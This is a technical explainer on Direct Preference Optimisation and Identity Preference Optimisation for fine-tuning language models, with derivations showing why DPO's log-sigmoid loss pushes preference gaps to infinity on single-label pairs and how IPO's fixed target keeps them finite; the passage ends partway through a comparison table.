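# DPO and IPO: why the log-sigmoid loss drives preference probabilities to extremes, and whether a fixed target prevents it

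## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and three probabilities that can become extreme

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on preferences. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. Training raises the probability the model gives to the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a separate reward model to score responses, then use a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to raise the language model's score. DPO needs neither step. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for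 PPO at its best setting.

Developers of open models still use DPO. In *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, Lambert counts Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, among the models with a DPO stage, though he thinks most laboratories have the engineering resources to reach higher peak performance by other means. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind made an early criticism in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), where they argued that DPO is prone to overfit its preference data. They proposed Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which uses the same pairs but regresses the gap to a finite target.

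A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer loses the variety it had before. Near-certainty about which answer people prefer is also wrong where people disagree. In one of the summary comparisons that Rafailov and colleagues ran, human judges agreed with each other only 65% of the time.

### Pairs, rewards and the reference model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). The Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, used in the original DPO experiments, contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in such a pair with a human label. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), most popular datasets today instead use labels from a strong language model. Olmo 3's developers took the chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones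 from a model of the same family with 0.6 billion, so the label depended only on which model wrote the response.

The label records which response was preferred, but not what share of people would prefer it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the true preference for y over y′ as the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers y. If 80% of people would choose y, the true preference is 0.8, but a single label records one person's choice, so it can only be 1 or 0.

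To get from labels to scores, both RLHF and DPO rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y), and that the difference between two rewards fixes the probability that one response beats the other:

p(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a reward lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95, but no finite lead gives exactly 1.

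The Bradley–Terry model makes a substantive assumption about people's preferences. If A beats B in 75% of comparisons, which is odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C equally often, the model multiplies the odds, so A must beat C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that some error remains when preferences break this rule, however large the network. Circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) break it, and preferences with a consistent ranking can too.

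The other ingredient is a restraint on how far the model may move. Training starts from a reference model π_ref, usually a language model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning on good answers, and developers keep a frozen copy of it for comparison. In RLHF the new model π then maximises

average reward of π's responses − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses that π generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient β, written τ in the IPO paper, sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the model near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and preserves diversity by preventing a collapse onto single high-reward answers.

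### From the objective to the loss

This objective has an exact solution, and DPO follows from it in a few lines. Write the KL term out, divide by β and change the sign, and the task becomes to minimise the average of

log( π(y | x) / [π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)] ).

If the expression in square brackets were a probability distribution, this average would itself be a KL divergence, and it would reach its minimum, zero, when π equalled that distribution. The bracket does not sum to 1 over all responses, but dividing it by its own sum Z(x) repairs that and adds only a term that does not depend on π. The optimal model is therefore

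π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO experiments, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's probability, relative to the others, by e^10, or about 22,000.

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes the formula hard to use directly. DPO gets round the difficulty by reading the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

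r(x, y) = β · log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x).

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β · log Z(x), so it cancels. What remains is a preference probability that depends only on the language model and its reference:

p(y_w beats y_l) = σ( β · log[π_r(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log[π_r(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

The last step replaces π_r with the model being trained, π, and fits π by maximum likelihood, which means making the observed labels as probable as possible. The quantity β · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) now serves as a reward and is usually called the implicit reward.

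A shorter notation makes the behaviour of the loss easier to see. Let h, the log-ratio gap, be the log of the trained model's odds of chosen against rejected, minus the same quantity for the reference model:

h = log[π(y_w | x)/π(y_l | x)] − log[π_ref(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)].

The DPO loss for one pair is then

−log σ(βh).

In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) also write the DPO loss with one log-ratio inside the sigmoid. Computing this log-ratio takes four log-probabilities, one for each of the two responses under the policy and under the reference model.

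When training begins, the two models are identical, so h is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The slope of the loss with respect to h is −β · σ(−βh). Its size is β/2 at the start and about a tenth of that when βh reaches 3. The slope never reaches zero, so when all the labels for a pair have the same winner, no finite h minimizes the loss.

### Preference probability, odds and absolute probability

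Claims that DPO makes probabilities extreme can refer to any of three quantities, and these need not move together.

The *implicit preference probability*, σ(βh), is the probability that DPO's Bradley–Terry model gives to the chosen response winning. It measures change since the start of training, so every pair begins at 0.5, even when the reference model already strongly favours one response. Wills and colleagues point out that a value above 0.5 means only that the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's has risen relative to the reference. The model may still be more likely to write the rejected response.

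The *odds of chosen against rejected*, π(y_w | x)/π(y_l | x), compare how likely the model is to produce each response. They equal the reference model's odds multiplied by e^h. This formula does not contain β, which causes much of the confusion.

The *absolute probability* of a response is π(y | x). It enters the loss only through the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so multiplying both by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. The derivation has the same invariance, since adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference. Probabilities must still sum to 1 over all responses, but the two responses are a tiny part of that sum, and any probability they lose can go to text outside the data.

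For a pair with h = 30 and β = 0.1, the implicit preference probability is σ(3), about 0.95, but the policy's odds of producing the preferred response rather than the rejected one have grown by a factor of e^30, about 10^13, from the reference model's. The table shows two ways this can happen when the reference model gives both responses the same probability.

| | Log-probability of chosen | Log-probability of rejected | h | Implicit preference probability | Odds of chosen against rejected |
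|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −300 | −300 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Trained model A | −285 | −315 | 30 | 0.95 | about 10^13 |
| Trained model B | −310 | −340 | 30 | 0.95 | about 10^13 |

Models A and B both have a loss of 0.049 after training. Training made the chosen response about 3 million times more likely in model A but about 22,000 times less likely in model B. Model B's loss is low only because the rejected response's probability fell by an even larger factor.

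Small changes in token probabilities can produce a gap of 30, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word pieces from which a language model builds text. If both responses have 150 tokens, the gap reaches 30 when each token of the chosen response becomes about 10% more probable and each token of the rejected one about 10% less probable.

If p is the implicit preference probability, the odds have grown by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). At β = 0.1 the exponent is ten, so a mild preference of 0.6 already corresponds to 58-fold growth in the odds, and a preference of 0.8 to about a million-fold growth. This growth does not require labelling error or overfitting, because when Bradley–Terry holds, the correct solution of the KL-regularised objective at that β has such odds. For summarisation, Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.5, where a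 preference of 0.95 corresponds to growth of only about 400-fold. Large odds alone are therefore weak evidence that the log-sigmoid loss has caused a problem. An implicit preference probability far above the share of people who prefer the chosen response is much better evidence.

Training logs contain enough information to recover all three quantities. The "rewards" in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of an open-source training library, are implicit rewards, so dividing them by β gives the change in log-probability. Hugging Face's model card for *zephyr-7b-dpo-full-beta-0.2* reports an average reward of −3.22 for chosen responses and −7.34 for rejected ones on its evaluation set, a margin of 4.11. If β was 0.2, as the model's name indicates, the average h is about 20.6. For a pair with that gap, the implicit preference probability is 0.98, and the odds of the chosen response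 over the rejected one have grown by a factor of nearly a billion.

Yet the average log-probability is −314.6 for the chosen responses and −282.6 for the rejected ones, so the trained model still assigns the rejected responses much higher probability. This may be because the chosen responses are longer, since longer responses tend to have lower totals. The log-probability of the chosen responses has also fallen by about 16 on average, which corresponds to a roughly ten-million-fold drop in probability. The margin alone doesn't show this, and could be misread as evidence that the model had learned to write the chosen answers.

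The same card also shows overconfidence. The model ranks 77% of the evaluation pairs correctly, but its loss is 0.79, worse than the 0.69 of a model with h = 0 on every pair. This happens because the loss is asymmetric. A correctly ranked pair with βh = 4 adds 0.02 to the total loss, while a wrongly ranked one with βh = −4 adds 4.02, so a minority of confident mistakes is enough to raise the average above 0.69. A gentler run, Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, has an average margin of only 0.66, ranks 74% of its pairs correctly and has a loss of 0.55. The comparison is loose, because the two runs differ in more than their margins and may not share an evaluation set, but the much wider margin came with only three percentage points more accuracy and a clearly worse loss.

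## Why the log-sigmoid loss has no finite optimum when every pair has one winner

The slope of the DPO loss with respect to the gap h is −β · σ(−βh), where σ(−βh) is the probability under DPO's preference model that the rejected response wins. As h grows, this probability falls and the slope shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, so the loss keeps decreasing and approaches 0 only as h grows without limit.

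| βh | Implicit preference probability | Loss | Size of the slope in h | Growth in the odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5β | none |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119β | about 5 × 10^8 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.0067β | about 5 × 10^21 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045β | about 3 × 10^43 |

The loss falls by less than 0.007 as βh rises from 5 to 10, a drop that would be hard to see on a training curve. At β = 0.1, the same increase in βh multiplies the policy's odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21.

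### Growth with the logarithm of training time

The speed of this growth has an exact solution for a single pair. Gradient descent with small steps approximates gradient flow, a continuous process in which h rises at a rate proportional to the size of the slope:

dh/dt = cβ · σ(−βh).

Here t is training time, and c combines the learning rate with how strongly the parameters affect the gap. If each response has one adjustable score of its own, c is constant. Writing z for βh turns the equation into

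dz/dt = cβ² / (1 + e^z).

Moving the terms in z to one side gives (1 + e^z) dz = cβ² dt. Training starts with z = 0, so integrating both sides gives

z + e^z = cβ²t + 1.

Once z is above about 3, e^z makes up nearly all of the left side, and z is close to log(cβ²t). The gap therefore grows logarithmically with training time, and each further unit of z multiplies the total time by about 2.7. With time measured in units of 1/(cβ²), z reaches 2 at 8.4, 5 at 152 and 10 at about 22,000. At large z, the loss is close to e^(−z), so it falls roughly as 1/t.

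The more aggressive of the two Hugging Face runs described above had an average margin of 4.11 on its evaluation pairs. A single pair following this equation would reach that margin after 64 units and would take 58 times as long to reach twice that margin.

β enters the solution twice, once in the speed at which z grows and once in the conversion from z back to h. Late in training h is about log(cβ²t)/β. When ct is 10,000, the gap is about 46 at β = 0.1 and 9 at β = 1. When ct is 100 million, the gaps are about 138 and 18. A larger β makes the gap grow faster at the very start, where the slope is β/2, and more slowly later on, but at neither setting does it level off.

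### Whether shrinking gradients end the growth

Vanishing gradients slow the growth of βh but never quite stop it. With plain gradient descent, reaching βh = 10 takes about 145 times as long as reaching 5. The optimisers that developers use for language models offset part of this slowdown.

The same behaviour occurs in logistic regression when the data are linearly separable. Logistic regression predicts the probability of a yes label as σ(w · x), where x is a list of features and w is a list of weights. The data are linearly separable if some w puts every example on the correct side of 50%. DPO reduces to this problem when the policy is log-linear, meaning that log(π/π_ref) is a weighted sum of a response's features plus a normalising term. Both responses to a prompt have the same normalising term, so it cancels, leaving h = w · x, where x is now the chosen response's features minus the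 rejected response's.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analysed what gradient descent does to such a loss. They proved that the weights follow

w(t) = ŵ · log t + a remainder that grows at most like log log t,

while the loss falls as 1/t. Both rates match the single-pair solution. The fixed vector ŵ points in the direction that separates the examples by the widest margin relative to the size of the weights.

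This growth does little harm to a classifier, because doubling all the weights leaves every w · x on the same side of zero and so doesn't change the classifier's decisions. Soudry and colleagues argue that long training can even improve those decisions, because the direction of the weights keeps moving closer to ŵ after the training error reaches zero. The decisions can improve even while the loss on validation data rises. In DPO the size of w · x matters as well as its sign, because the odds of the model writing one response rather than the other grow by a factor of e^h.

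The slow logarithmic rate also depends on steps that shrink along with the gradient. Nacson and Lee, in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove for linear models with an exponential loss that larger steps that compensate for the vanishing gradient improve the convergence rate from 1/log t to log t/√t. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) gives a rate of 1/t for normalised gradient descent, which divides each gradient by its length. These rates measure how quickly the classifier's margin approaches the best possible margin. They improve because larger steps make the weights grow faster, and early training has less effect on the direction of the weights as they grow.

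Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of how large that parameter's recent gradients have been, so a gradient a thousand times smaller can produce a step of about the same size. With a constant learning rate, the gap of a single pair then grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam tends towards a different separating direction from gradient descent. The choice of optimiser therefore affects the direction and speed of the growth, but the loss has no finite minimum with either one.

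Adam stops evening out the steps once the gradients are far below the small constant, typically 10^(−8), that developers add to its divisor to avoid dividing by zero. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Adam with a fixed positive constant ends up in the same direction as gradient descent. If h itself were the only parameter and β were 0.1, the slope would fall to 10^(−8) at βh of about 16, when the odds would have grown by a factor of 10^70. In a large model the gradient is spread over billions of parameters, so the constant takes effect earlier.

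Training on many pairs at once imposes a second limit. Adam rescales each parameter's gradient, and that gradient combines contributions from all the pairs in a batch. Pairs that the model has yet to fit keep the divisor large, so a pair with a nearly vanished gradient gets little compensation while they remain. Most training runs also lower the learning rate towards zero. Every real run therefore ends with finite gaps, but their size depends largely on the number of steps and the learning-rate schedule, and nothing in the loss makes that size correct.

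### Single labels and repeated labels

Whether the gap has a finite optimum depends on the labels. Suppose many people compare the same two responses, and a share q of them prefers y_w. The average loss is then

−q · log σ(z) − (1 − q) · log σ(−z),

and its derivative in z is σ(z) − q. The derivative is zero when the model's probability equals the observed share, which happens at

z = βh = log(q/(1 − q)).

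For any q strictly between 0 and 1, the log-odds of q are finite, and they are the only minimum because the loss is convex. Wills and colleagues state the general result that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the predictor, DPO's logistic loss is minimized at the log-odds of the true preference, which are infinite when the preference is certain.

Dissenting labels give the loss a finite optimum. They contribute a gradient of (1 − q) · σ(z), which narrows the gap and grows as the model becomes more confident. The majority labels contribute q · σ(−z) in the other direction, and this shrinks towards zero. The two cancel at some finite z. Even one dissenting label in a hundred puts the optimum at z = 4.6.

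Most preference datasets contain no such dissent, because each pair has a single label. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, expect one annotation per pair, or at most a few, in many practical situations. If 80% of people prefer one answer, a single label has an 80% chance of favoring that answer, in which case the loss approaches its infimum as z → +∞, and a 20% chance of favoring the other, in which case it does so as z → −∞.

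Collecting a few more labels per pair does not reliably solve the problem, because a pair taken alone still has no finite optimum when all its labels agree. With a true preference of 0.8, this happens 68% of the time with two independent labels, 33% with five and 11% with ten.

For some datasets, collecting more labels per pair would still give each pair only one winner. Olmo 3's rule always chooses the larger model's response, so the labels are one-sided by design rather than because of sampling error.

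Genuine unanimity can also occur when one answer is only slightly better. If two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake, nearly everyone will prefer the correct one, though few would call it far better. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward depends only on the degree of agreement, so perfect agreement on a trivial point implies an infinite difference in reward.

### Why β does not supply the missing limit

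One might expect a large enough β to keep the gap finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show why it fails when one response always wins. For the Bradley–Terry model to give a probability of exactly 1, the reward difference r(y_w) − r(y_l) must be infinite. The formula for the optimal policy then gives

π(y_l)/π(y_w) = [π_ref(y_l)/π_ref(y_w)] · exp(−[r(y_w) − r(y_l)]/β) = 0,

and dividing an infinite difference by any finite β leaves it infinite. The rejected response gets probability zero at β = 0.1 and at β = 1,000.

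The original objective, reward minus β times the KL divergence, leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of one half each. A policy that gives one of them zero probability has a KL divergence of log 2 from the reference, so the penalty is about 0.07 at β = 0.1 and 69 at β = 100. Both penalties are finite, so an unlimited gain in reward outweighs them.

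The weakening is gradual, as the optimum for repeated labels makes clear.

| Share of labels for the chosen response | Optimal βh | Optimal h at β = 0.1 | Optimal h at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 13.9 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 46.0 | 9.2 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 69.1 | 13.8 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

When the share of labels favoring the winner is below 100%, making β five times larger makes DPO's optimal gap h five times smaller. But the β needed to hold h at a given level rises with the share. Keeping h at 10 takes a β of 0.14 at 80%, 0.46 at 99% and 0.69 at 99.9%, and no β is large enough at 100%. With IPO, β still controls the gap at 100%, where the optimum is h = 1/(2β).

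Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds scale on which DPO in effect measures preferences. Raising a preference probability from 0.5 to 0.73 adds one unit of reward on this scale, and so does raising it from 0.99 to 0.996. The scale has no upper limit, so the closer preferences are to unanimous, the less the KL penalty restrains the policy.

### Many pairs and shared parameters

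A language model trains on thousands of pairs with one set of parameters, so a result about a single pair needs extending. Fisch and colleagues prove a version for whole datasets under strong assumptions. Their Proposition 1 leaves out prompts and supposes that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for every response. Under these conditions the ratio

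[π(y_w) · π_ref(y_l)] / [π(y_l) · π_ref(y_w)],

which is e^h, goes to infinity for every pair at every global minimum of the DPO loss, whatever the value of β. "Minimum" here has to mean a limit, since no finite parameters attain it. The result concerns only the ratio, and the chosen response's own probability can still fall.

The pairs share no responses and each response has its own parameter, so training can widen one pair's gap without changing another's. The total loss therefore splits into separate single-pair problems, and the loss for each pair approaches its infimum only as the gap goes to infinity. Fisch and colleagues add that β can slow the approach to this degenerate solution but does not change the solution.

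A finite optimum can exist when responses appear in several pairs, but only if the comparisons contradict one another. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with one label each. The three gaps must sum to zero, because each response's log-ratio is added once and subtracted once. They therefore cannot all be positive, and the optimum is h = 0 for all three. This is an exception to the rule that the loss has no finite optimum when every pair has a single winner. If A beats C instead, the labels form a consistent ranking and all three gaps grow without limit.

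Dropping the separate parameters is a bigger step towards a real language model, and here the theory of logistic regression helps. In a log-linear policy, all pairs share the weights w. Suppose there is a direction u in which moving the weights would widen every gap, so that u · x is positive for each pair. The slope of the total loss along u is then

−β · Σ σ(−βh_i) · (u · x_i),

summed over the pairs. Every term in the sum is positive, so the slope is negative at all finite weights and no finite weights can be a minimum. From this Soudry and colleagues derive their Lemma 1, which in DPO's terms means that gradient descent with a small enough learning rate drives every gap to infinity. The lemma requires separable data, with no need for disjoint pairs or separate parameters.

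Sharing can even speed up the growth for some pairs. For the pairs whose gaps are hardest to widen, βh grows as about log t, as in the single-pair solution. For a pair whose features line up better with ŵ, βh might grow as about 3 log t, because updates for the harder pairs keep widening its gap after its own gradient has almost vanished.

Fisch and colleagues also analyze shared parameters in a bag-of-words model, where each word has one parameter and a response's probability depends only on how often each word occurs in it. For a single pair, gradient descent moves the parameters along the difference between the two responses' word counts, so the gap obeys the equation z + e^z = cβ²t + 1 from above, with c proportional to the squared length of that difference. The squared length is 2 if the responses differ by one swapped word, and 40 if they differ by twenty swaps between different words.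 The pair with twenty swaps reaches a given gap twenty times faster, but both gaps grow without bound.

Sharing parameters across pairs can make the data inseparable. Suppose five pairs each contain a long and a short response, and the long response wins in four of them. A model whose only parameter is a general preference for length cannot treat the exception differently from the rest. The effect is the same as having five labels for one pair, and the optimum is βh = log 4, an implicit preference of 0.8 for the longer response. A model too small to memorise individual pairs has to average over them in this way, so it has a finite optimum even though each pair has only one label.

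If each of the five pairs also has its own parameter, on the same scale as the shared one, the model can fit the exception separately. The data become separable, and all five gaps diverge. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues also gives the growth of the shared length parameter. Its weight in the widest-margin solution is one half, so β times the parameter grows like half of log t. On a new pair, the model has only the shared parameter, so its implicit preference for the longer response tends to 1, though only 80% of the labels favoured length. The exception would have held this preference at 0.8 if the model could not have fitted it separately.

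Language models are far closer to this second case. Fisch and colleagues point out that these models can have billions of parameters, many more than there are preference pairs. The theorems for linear models do not carry over directly to deep networks, and Soudry and colleagues extend theirs only to training one layer of a network in a restricted setting. A weaker result holds without linearity. Each pair's loss is positive at every finite gap, so if a network can widen all its training gaps together without limit, no finite parameters minimise the total loss. A large parameter count makes such widening plausible but does not prove it is possible, and contradictory comparisons like those in the A, B, C example would prevent it in a network of any size.

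### Why a separate reward model can keep the gap finite

RLHF starts from the same labels and the same Bradley–Terry model, so its reward model has the same problem. The loss for one pair is −log σ(d), where d is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. If the pair has only one winner, no finite d minimises this loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is still more robust than DPO in practice, because the reward model ends up underfitted and developers often regularise it deliberately. The policy is therefore trained on finite rewards. DPO loses this protection because it skips the reward model.

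Adding a penalty of λd²/2 to the reward model's loss for one pair keeps the optimal reward difference d finite. The minimum lies where σ(−d) = λd, which gives d of about 1.6 for λ = 0.1 and 3.4 for λ = 0.01, so a penalty ten times weaker only about doubles the difference. The optimal policy for these rewards has a gap of h = d/β. Because d is finite, β again controls the size of this gap. For d = 1.6, the gap is 16 at β = 0.1 and 1.6 at β = 1.

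Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same solution, even for preferences that don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, provided that the reward model's loss has a minimiser. They add this condition to exclude rewards that diverge to plus or minus infinity. With one label per pair, the condition often fails, and the proof then doesn't show that the two methods produce the same policy.

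The paper offers its account of underfitting as an observation about practice and does not test it, since its experiments compare DPO with IPO and include no reward model. The account also depends on how developers train the reward model. An expressive reward model trained long enough on one-sided labels, without regularisation, would produce ever larger reward differences, and the policy's probability of the rejected responses would again approach zero. Fisch and colleagues rely on a weaker guarantee, that any reward model with finite outputs implies a preference probability strictly between 0 and 1.

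DPO can be underfitted too, most simply by stopping training early. If training stops when a pair has βh = 1.6, the policy's gap equals the one a reward difference of 1.6 would produce in RLHF. But in RLHF, developers can stop training the reward model, check it on held-out comparisons, and then optimise the policy for as long as they like with the reward difference fixed. In DPO, the same updates fit the preferences and change the policy, so training the policy further on one-sided labels also enlarges its implicit rewards.

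## How IPO replaces the open-ended push with a fixed target

DPO in effect measures preferences in log-odds, a scale with no upper limit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues treat the scale as a choice. In their general objective, ΨPO (Ψ is the Greek letter psi), training looks for the model π that maximises

average of Ψ(p(y beats y′)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y is a response sampled from π, and y′ is one sampled from μ, the distribution that produced the dataset's responses. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function of the true preference probability p(y beats y′), and it determines how much weight an increase in that probability gets relative to the KL penalty.

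### The log-odds scale and the identity

Suppose Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) and the Bradley–Terry model holds. Then Ψ(p(y beats y′)) equals r(y) − r(y′), and averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant. Up to that constant, the objective is the same as RLHF's, reward minus a KL penalty, so it has the same optimum as DPO.

On this scale, raising a preference probability from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 2.20 units, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds slightly more, 2.31, even though the probability rises by only 0.009 instead of 0.4.

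IPO sets Ψ(q) = q, the identity function that gives the method its name. The same two improvements are now worth 0.4 and 0.009, and the objective becomes

win rate of π against μ − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

A win rate cannot exceed 1, so π can gain only a finite amount. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives this bound as the intuitive reason IPO avoids the over-optimisation seen in DPO, where an unbounded reward can dominate the KL term.

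The bound also limits how far the optimal policy can move from the reference model. The reference has a KL penalty of zero, and the optimal policy scores at least as well on the objective, so its penalty cannot exceed its gain in win rate. If the reference model generated the responses in the data, its win rate against them is one half. The gain is then at most one half, and the KL divergence is at most 1/(2β), or 5 at β = 0.1. By comparison, a model that always wrote one response with a log-probability of −300 under the reference would have a divergence of 300. The limit of 5 applies to the exact optimum of the objective, which assumes that the true preferences are known.

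### From the objective to a regression

Developers could optimise IPO's objective with reinforcement learning, using the win rate as the reward, but they would first have to estimate that win rate. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues instead derive a loss that needs only the labelled pairs.

Write g(y) for the average win rate of y against responses from μ. The closed-form solution of the RLHF objective holds for any reward, so with g as the reward the optimal policy is

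π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/β) / Z.

Dividing this formula for one response by the same formula for another removes Z. Taking logarithms then gives the optimal log-ratio gap for any two responses:

h*(y, y′) = [g(y) − g(y′)]/β.

DPO inserts its version of this relation into the Bradley–Terry model and maximises the likelihood of the labels. IPO treats the relation as a set of equations, one for each pair of responses, and minimises the squared error with which a policy satisfies them:

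L(π) = average over y and y′ from μ of ( h(y, y′) − [g(y) − g(y′)]/β )².

The optimal policy satisfies every equation, so its loss is zero. Theorem 2 of the IPO paper proves that no other policy is even a local minimum, provided that μ, π_ref and all the policies considered give positive probability to the same responses. In the proof, each response has a logit, a score that can take any value, and a softmax turns these logits into the policy's probabilities. The loss is quadratic in the logits and curves upwards in every direction except the one that raises all the logits by the same amount, which doesn't change the policy.

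If the condition on μ fails, very different policies can minimize the loss. Suppose there are three responses, the reference gives each a probability of one third, and the data contain only the first two, with the first always preferred. At β = 1 the loss is zero whenever the first response is e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely as the second. The policies (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and (0.05, 0.03, 0.92) both have this ratio to within rounding, although the second policy nearly always gives the third response, which is not in the data.

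The next obstacle is that g is unknown, because the dataset contains only labels. Let I be 1 if y won the comparison and 0 if it lost. Proposition 3 states that, up to a constant that does not depend on π, L(π) equals

average over y and y′ from μ of ( h(y, y′) − I/β )².

This is surprising because the replacement is wrong for any particular pair. For example, two evenly matched responses can have equal win rates, so g(y) − g(y′) = 0, while their labels average 0.5. The errors cancel only when averaged over the whole distribution of pairs.

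To see why, write u(y) for log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], so that h = u(y) − u(y′). When the two squares are multiplied out, both contain h², and the terms without π make no difference to the minimum. Only the products of h with the quantity it should match remain. Given y, the label averages g(y), and given y′ it averages 1 − g(y′), so

average of h · I = average of u(y) · g(y) − average of u(y′) · (1 − g(y′)) = average of u(y) · (2g(y) − 1).

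For the original loss, the corresponding product is

average of h · [g(y) − g(y′)] = 2 · average of u(y) · g(y) − 2 · average of u(y) · average of g(y).

Every comparison has one winner, so g averages one half and the two results agree. The argument relies on h being a function of y minus the same function of y′, and on y and y′ being drawn independently from μ.

The identity function suits this step because 0/1 labels average to the true preference probability p, so a label can be used in place of p. Squaring the labels would not give a substitute for p², since 0 and 1 are unchanged by squaring and the average would still be p.

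One step remains. Each labelled pair supplies two terms, one with the chosen response first and I = 1, the other with the rejected response first and I = 0. Using both reduces the variance of the loss. Swapping the responses only changes the sign of h, so the contribution of one pair is

½ · [(h − 1/β)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²).

The last term is a constant. What remains is the IPO loss,

(h − 1/(2β))².

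The target gap 1/(2β) is thus the midpoint between 1/β, the value for a win, and 0, the value for a loss. The derivation does not use the Bradley–Terry model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the closed-form policy above is the only minimum of the weighted version of this loss for any table of preference probabilities, provided every response has some chance of being sampled.

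Real datasets often break the independence assumption. In Olmo 3's data, for example, the two responses in a pair came from different models. IPO still pulls the gap for each pair to 1/(2β), but Proposition 3 no longer guarantees that the result maximises a win rate minus a KL penalty.

### The gradient below and above the target

The slope of the IPO loss with respect to h is 2(h − 1/(2β)). It is negative below the target, zero at the target and positive above it. With β = 0.1, the target is 5. A pair at h = 3 has a slope of −4, so training raises h. A pair at h = 8 has a slope of 6, so training lowers h, which reduces the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one.

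The gradient-flow calculation for a single DPO pair has a simple counterpart here. If h changes at a rate of c times the slope, in the downhill direction, then

h = [1/(2β)] · (1 − e^(−2ct)).

Under IPO, the gap covers 90% of the distance to its target by ct = 1.15 and 99% by ct = 2.3, whatever the value of β. Ten times more training after that barely changes the gap. Under DPO, the same extra training would add about 2.3 to βh, or 23 to h at β = 0.1.

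*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) places both losses in a larger family of the form f(βh), where f is convex, and relates the strength of regularisation to the shape of f for large gaps. By this measure, IPO's squared loss regularises more strongly than DPO's logistic loss at the same β.

The two losses are much more alike at the start of training. For small h, DPO's loss is approximately

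log 2 − βh/2 + β²h²/8.

This parabola has its minimum at h = 2/β, which is 20 at β = 0.1, compared with IPO's target of 5. Early in training, DPO therefore resembles IPO with a β one quarter as large. The resemblance ends well before h reaches 20, and the true DPO loss is still decreasing at that point. Tang and colleagues conclude that DPO needs a larger β than IPO for the same degree of regularisation, so using the same β for both methods does not regularise them equally.

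### The optimum when people disagree

Suppose many people compare the same two responses and a share q prefers y_w. With T for the target 1/(2β), the average IPO loss is

q · (h − T)² + (1 − q) · (h + T)²,

because a dissenting label pulls the gap towards −T. Setting the derivative to zero gives

h = (2q − 1) · T = (2q − 1)/(2β).

The table compares this with DPO's optimum, log(q/(1 − q))/β, at β = 0.1. The odds columns give the policy's odds of writing y_w rather than y_l, divided by the reference model's odds.

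| Share preferring y_w | DPO: optimal h | DPO: growth in odds | IPO: optimal h | IPO: growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | none | 0 | none |
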